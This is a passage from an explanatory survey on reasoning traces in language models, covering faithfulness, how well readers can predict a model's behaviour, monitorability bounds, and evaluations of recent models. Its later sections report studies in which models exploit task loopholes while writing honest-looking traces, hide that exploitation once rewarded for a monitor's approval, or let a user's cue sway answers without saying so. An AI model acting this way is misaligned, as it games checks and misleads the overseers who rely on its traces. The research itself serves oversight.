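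So an irrelevant trace seems to be enough when the model can work out the answer internally. Longer calculations need intermediate results in the trace, but the trace need not be perfect. When the training traces were scrambled at a rate of 10%, the model still reached 60.1% accuracy on calculations with 23 operations, although none of the traces it wrote passed the checks. At a rate of 30%, accuracy fell to 27.8%.

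Kambhampati's group also tested whether the traces that teach best are the ones people can follow. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that students learned most from R1's traces, which people rated the least predictable, comprehensible and faithful, and the most tiring to read. Correct program-generated traces got the best ratings but produced the weakest students. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) found that the differences in ratings between these two kinds of trace were statistically significant. The faithfulness ratings measure only how faithful a trace seemed.

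The group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), argues that researchers shouldn't treat intermediate tokens as a record of thought. The experiments show that better answers aren't evidence of valid traces. But the maze and school maths models were small and each was trained on a single kind of problem, so the results don't show that a large model's traces are generally meaningless.

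### Comparing predictions with and without the answer

Self-distillation and Piao and Park's token credits both compare a model's predictions for a trace with and without the answer in its prompt. If the model's probabilities were fully consistent, Bayes' rule would make the change in a token's log-probability equal to the likelihood gain from that token:

$$\log \frac{p(t_j \mid q, a, t_{<j})}{p(t_j \mid q, t_{<j})} = \log \frac{p(a \mid q, t_{\le j})}{p(a \mid q, t_{<j})}.$$

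Real models satisfy this equation only roughly, because an answer in the prompt also changes how a model writes. But the equation shows why the comparison can favour tokens that merely reveal the answer, as Piao and Park warned. In trace B, the sentence that states the price raises the probability of 12 from 0.20 to 0.96, so seeing the answer should make that sentence 4.8 times as likely. The first sentence of trace A raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.50, a factor of 2.5. A student trained in proportion to these factors would learn to state answers more than to work them out.

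This may partly explain why self-distillation has helped instruction-tuned models but harmed some that already reason at length. The method helps most when the answer lets the model find steps it would otherwise miss and those steps make sense without the answer.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, try to meet both conditions. Their teacher, Qwen3-32B, failed all 64 attempts at about 13% of the problems in a 2025 maths competition, so ordinary distillation would have no correct traces for those problems. HEAL finds the point in the first third of a failed trace where the teacher's uncertainty rises most, goes back one step and gives the teacher a hint based on the known answer. The teacher then continues from its own opening.

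To filter out traces that merely jump to the answer, HEAL computes a ratio for each step $s_i$:

$$\frac{\text{perplexity of } s_i \text{ without the answer}}{-\log p(a \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_i) + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The ratio is high when a step is surprising and the answer is nearly certain after it, as when the result suddenly appears in a trace. HEAL ignores the last two steps, where the answer normally appears, and discards the 20% of traces with the highest peak ratios. The complete method, which also introduces harder traces gradually, produced better students than ordinary distillation.

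The filter can still discard good traces and keep bad ones. A clever step that solves most of a problem is also surprising and makes the answer nearly certain, so HEAL may discard some of the traces a student could learn most from. A trace that works backwards from the answer in small, plausible steps would pass.

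## Can a reader predict the writer's behaviour from its trace?

Someone who reads a trace for an explanation often wants to know what the model will do in other cases, whether or not it will be right. The reader then has to predict the writer's answer instead of the correct one, usually for a different question. Simulatability is how well an observer can do this. Most studies measure it by accuracy, and credit the trace with the difference it makes:

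$$\text{simulatability gain} = \text{accuracy with the trace} - \text{accuracy without it}.$$

Leakage-adjusted simulatability also measures how well a reader can predict the writer's output, but on the same question the trace was about, so the reader can often copy the output from the trace. Copying is harder if the reader has to predict the writer's output on a new question.

In the pen example, suppose the reader has to predict the writer's price for 30 pens. Without a trace, it would probably predict the correct price, 20 pounds. Trace D contains a wrong price per pen, so seeing it may raise the probability the reader gives to 45 pounds. If the writer does answer 45, trace D has improved the prediction, even though it lowered the probability the reader gives to the correct answer. Trace A suggests the writer will answer 20. If the writer had only remembered the answer 12 and can't price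 30 pens, trace A misleads the reader. A test on new questions can therefore expose a trace that is unfaithful despite its high likelihood gain.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) bases a test of faithfulness on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model behaves on related inputs. But a trace that improves predictions may still be unfaithful, because it can help by supplying facts about the task that would improve predictions about any competent model.

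### Facts about the task and facts about the writer

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested three models on 1,204 pairs of questions. Each pair was about a single Wikipedia passage, which didn't always contain an answer. GPT-5-mini received the passage, the model's answer to the first question and the text of the second, and had to predict the model's exact answer to the second. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5-mini's accuracy.

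| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence of the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Traces helped by far the most. But when Hong and Roth used Llama's traces to predict the answers of Mistral and Qwen, accuracy rose by 18.2 points on average, about three quarters of the 24.0-point gain for Llama itself. That comparison probably overstates how specific the traces are to Llama, because some models are easier to predict than others. Mistral's and Qwen's own traces added 20.3 points on average, so Llama's traces were about 90% as useful for predicting these models as their own.

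One of Hong and Roth's examples suggests why. The follow-up question was about the founding date of the Office of Eastern Medicine, but the model had written in its trace that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. The predictor guessed a date when it didn't have the trace, and correctly predicted that the model would give no answer when it did. The useful part of this trace is a fact about the passage, and it would have improved a prediction about any model that reads carefully.

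They also trained a smaller student to imitate the models' answers. Traces were the only kind of explanation that consistently helped the student, so answer leakage is less likely to account for the whole gain. This result doesn't show that the student learned anything specific to the writer, because traces can also teach the task.

Mayne and colleagues found clearer evidence of information about the writer. They used 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients whose profiles differ in at most two features. A model judged whether one patient had heart disease and explained its answer, and five other models predicted its judgement of the other patient. The researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

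$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If an explanation raises a reader's accuracy at predicting the writer's behaviour from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error, a normalized gain of 30%. Across the 18 models tested, the normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. These explanations were written for the user, but reasoning traces led to the same conclusion. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger.

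The choice of questions may explain the contrast with Hong and Roth. Careful readers agree on questions about a passage because the text usually determines the answer. Models can disagree about whether a patient has heart disease, since a short profile leaves room to weigh the features differently. A model's explanation can then show a reader how that model weighs the features.

About 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The predictors relied on this plausible principle, but it evidently didn't decide GPT-5.2's answer.

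### Training on altered questions

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turns the prediction test into a training method. In the main version, the writer answers a two-option question with a cue in the prompt, such as the user's own opinion. A second model, the simulator, reads the trace and the answer, then predicts what the writer would answer without the cue. To predict correctly every time, the simulator must be able to tell from the trace whether the cue changed the answer.

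If the simulator's prediction is wrong, the writer has up to ten attempts to rewrite its trace so that it correctly describes the cue's influence. Training then makes successful traces more likely and failed ones less likely. This discourages the writer from leaving a cue's influence out of the trace, but not from following the cue.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because a simulator that never suspects the cue will usually be right if cues seldom matter. Hase and Potts therefore use the geometric mean of two rates, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects (recall) and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears (specificity):

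$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}.$$

On a set of logical judgements, training raised GPT-OSS-120B's recall from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. At a specificity of 97%, the G-mean (the geometric mean of recall and specificity) would rise from about 34% to 92%. Across four datasets, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points. Prompting the model for faithful reasoning, or for more reasoning, helped much less.

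In one question, the user asked whether it was wrong for a woman to eat her husband's last donut and suggested it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with the user and wrote that eating it was a minor matter. After training, it first argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and gave the same answer as before training.

Two results suggest that the model did not merely learn a stock confession, even though its training examples are partly rewritten accounts that it produced after its answer was fixed. The false-alarm rate was low, whereas a model that confessed indiscriminately would raise many false alarms. On cues that never appeared in training, the G-mean reached 81% with rewriting, compared with about 67% when the researchers selected among the model's own traces without rewriting any. Rewriting was also about five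 times as fast.

The improvement was much smaller for cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose only from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an option. Hase and Potts suggest that this may be because the models have trouble with negation.

In another version of the method, a model writes more general variations of each question, for example by asking about "least" instead of "most". The researchers kept only variations on which the writer and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer. This controls well for facts about the task, because the simulator can't predict the writer's answer just by solving the problem itself. Training on these variations improved accuracy by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from answers that were easier to predict without the trace. Training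 on cues didn't carry over to variations, or vice versa, so the method seems to teach models to report particular kinds of influence.

### How much a trace can tell a monitor

A developer often needs to predict only one property of the writer's behaviour, such as whether a program it wrote cheats on its tests. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can make such a prediction. This requires the trace to contain the relevant information and the monitor to understand it.

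Monitorability doesn't require complete faithfulness. A model doing a long multiplication might not write down that 2 × 2 is 4, but a monitor that knows this can still follow the work. METR's relaxed standard similarly accepts an unacknowledged clue if the important steps are visible.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive a limit on how much a trace can help. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the trace, $O$ the output and $Y$ a property of the output. An ideal monitor knows the writer's exact probabilities. If $\delta$ is the rise in its accuracy when it reads the trace as well as the prompt, then

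$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y;Z \mid X)}.$$

The quantity under the root is twice the Shannon information, in nats, that the trace adds about the property.

Suppose half of a model's programs for some prompt cheat. A monitor that sees only the prompt has to guess, and is right 50% of the time. If it also sees the trace, it is right 60% of the time, for both cheating and honest programs. The trace adds 0.020 nats of information about whether a program cheats. For that amount of information, the upper bound on the gain in accuracy is 20 percentage points, twice the actual gain of 10.

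For a yes-or-no property, the bound is useful only when the trace adds little information about the property. An ideal monitor is right at least half the time without the trace, so its accuracy can't rise by more than 50 percentage points, and the bound already reaches 50 points when the trace adds 0.125 nats. The bound's clearest consequence is that a trace that adds no information about the property can't help any monitor.

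A trace can also be informative about the output without being informative about the property. Anwar and colleagues split the information as follows:

$$\underbrace{I(O;Z \mid X)}_{\text{about the whole output}} = \underbrace{I(Y;Z \mid X)}_{\text{about the property}} + \underbrace{I(O;Z \mid X,Y)}_{\text{about the rest of the output}}.$$

If a trace determines only the names of a program's variables, it helps a reader predict the program but not whether the program cheats, so all of its information is in the last term. Information about the output is therefore necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. This also limits what the editing tests can show, because an answer can depend on its trace in ways unrelated to the property being monitored.

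Real monitors do worse than the ideal one for two reasons. The information gap is the KL divergence between the writer's actual output probabilities after a trace and the probabilities the monitor would expect. The elicitation error is the divergence between the correct judgement of an output and the monitor's judgement of it. The loss of accuracy is at most

$$\sqrt{2\,(\text{information gap} + \text{elicitation error})}.$$

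If a model reasons in a private code, an outside monitor has a large information gap. Elicitation error occurs when the monitor understands that the program will return memorised test answers but considers this acceptable. With an information gap of 0.01 nats and an elicitation error of 0.01 nats, the monitor could lose up to 20 points. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models. A monitor that used the writer's own probabilities would have no information gap but could still misjudge the output.

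### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Because the property may be unknown during training, Anwar and colleagues reward information about the output as a whole. The model writes 16 traces for a prompt, each followed by an output. For trace $z_i$ and its output $o_i$, the reward is based on

$$\hat I_i = \log p(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} p(o_i \mid z_k, x).$$

This score resembles the likelihood gain, but the target is the output the writer produced, right or wrong, and the baseline is that output's average probability after all 16 traces instead of its probability with no trace. If all 16 traces make the same answer equally likely, the score is zero, even if every trace contains that answer. If eight traces lead to one program and eight to another, and each trace gives its own program a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the score is log(0.99/0.50), or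 0.68 nats.

A trace could get those 0.68 nats by explaining the choice of program or by copying the program out in advance. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two, a weakness it shares with the ordinary likelihood gain. The researchers divide the score by the output's length and cap the resulting reward. In their main experiments, the cap applied from about 0.03 nats per token, so copying more would not have raised the reward for a trace that was already moderately informative.

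They tested the reward on three tasks with loopholes. In coding, a program could pass by handling only the two visible tests. In maths, the checker accepted any negative number. In the third task, the model had to translate theorems into the formal language Lean, and a statement passed if it compiled, however empty it was. The models and the monitor each had 7 billion parameters.

On the maths and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the only reward was for passing. The models wrote what looked like honest working and then gave an output that used the loophole. Also rewarding traces that the monitor judged honest lowered its accuracy on all three tasks. With the information reward added to both, the monitor stayed accurate, though the result was less clear-cut on Lean. The coding model stopped exploiting the loophole, the maths model never started, and the Lean model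 exploited it less often.

Anwar and colleagues found no copying in these experiments. To test the risk more directly, they trained GPT-OSS-120B on graduate-level science questions, and some of the prompts described the reward.

| Reward | Prompt | Traces with the answer at least twice | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | Standard | 0.6% | 0.039 |
| Task only | Explains the formula and how to exploit it | 2.0% | 0.041 |
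| With information reward | Standard | 3.8% | 0.051 |
| With information reward | Mentions that predictable answers earn reward | 55.1% | 0.064 |
| With information reward | Explains the formula and how to exploit it | 26.0% | 0.058 |

The researchers conclude that current models don't seem to exploit the reward, because a judge found explicit attempts in only about 1% of traces. The repeated answers are harder to dismiss. When the prompt explained the formula, repetition was 13 times as common under the information reward as under the task reward alone, so the prompt can't be the only cause. The 55.1% figure had no such control. Repeating an answer isn't always an exploit, but a model told what the reward measures seems to move towards traces like B.

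### Measuring monitorability

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues called for standard evaluations of monitorability. OpenAI researchers published a set the same year and released most of its datasets in 2026. The set has three kinds of test. Intervention tests add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and check whether a monitor can detect the influence of that addition. Process tests use problems with few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can identify the steps. In outcome tests, the monitor predicts a property that the experimenters can verify, such as cheating on a coding task.

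Intervention tests have the same difficulty as the hint test, which is that some answers would have matched the hint anyway. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and 60 of 100 with it, and the monitor detects the hint's influence in 30 of those 60. If the hint caused exactly 40 of the 60 answers, all 30 detections could be among those 40, a success rate of 75%. But 20 of the detections could instead be among the other 20 answers, so that the monitor detected only 10 of the 40, a success rate of 25%.

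Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that OpenAI's measure gives the upper figure and derive a formula for the lower one. The choice between them can change a conclusion. After one kind of training, a small Qwen model's score on logic questions rose by 12.5 points using the upper figure but fell by 6.2 using the lower. The two figures are the same if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint.

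Chance variation causes another problem. OpenAI's original procedure kept every question on which the hint seemed to have any effect, including many where the apparent effect was noise. In a test of whether models deliberately give wrong answers, this made monitorability appear to drop late in one training run. Guan and colleagues now use some of the runs on each question to decide whether it qualifies and the rest to compute its score. With this change, too few questions qualified late in training for any score to be reliable, and the apparent drop disappeared.

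Having a model grade the trace directly takes fewer resources. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use two scales from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the user could follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same output. They grade only traces from correct answers to hard problems, which the model probably needed its trace to solve. Five models from 2025 scored between 97% and 100% of the maximum for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage.

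Scores this high leave little room to compare models. Anwar and colleagues' training runs are a harder test of the two scales because the monitor's accuracy varied. Legibility stayed above 3.9 out of 4 throughout, even for models whose traces concealed a loophole. The table lists the coverage scores.

| Reward | Coding | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and approval by the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
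| Task, approval and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

On every task, coverage was highest with the information reward. But on maths, it also rose from 2.13 to 3.27 when the model learned to win the monitor's approval, even though the monitor became less accurate. A made-up derivation can apparently pass for complete reasoning. Emmons and colleagues say that their scales don't measure faithfulness and can't replace tests against models that try to evade a monitor.

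### Current models

Recent results suggest that newer models won't necessarily be highly monitorable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), monitors that read only the prompt and the trace did worse with GPT-6 Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. This is mainly because Astra writes shorter traces, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. In most of the tests, the gap closed for longer traces.

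It remained in a test with health questions that included the patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the traces gave reasons that seemed independent of it. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the final answers did better with Astra than with Sol.

Other developers' reports are less detailed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the released tests to Beam, which matched GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the reasoning text of its Mythos 5 model was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

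Astra can also do more than Sol without a trace. The UK's AI Security Institute measured how hard a maths problem each model can solve without writing any reasoning, expressed as a length of time, and got 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. METR's case for relying on traces applies to tasks that a model can't do without one, so for Astra it doesn't cover many of the problems on which Sol still had to write out its reasoning.
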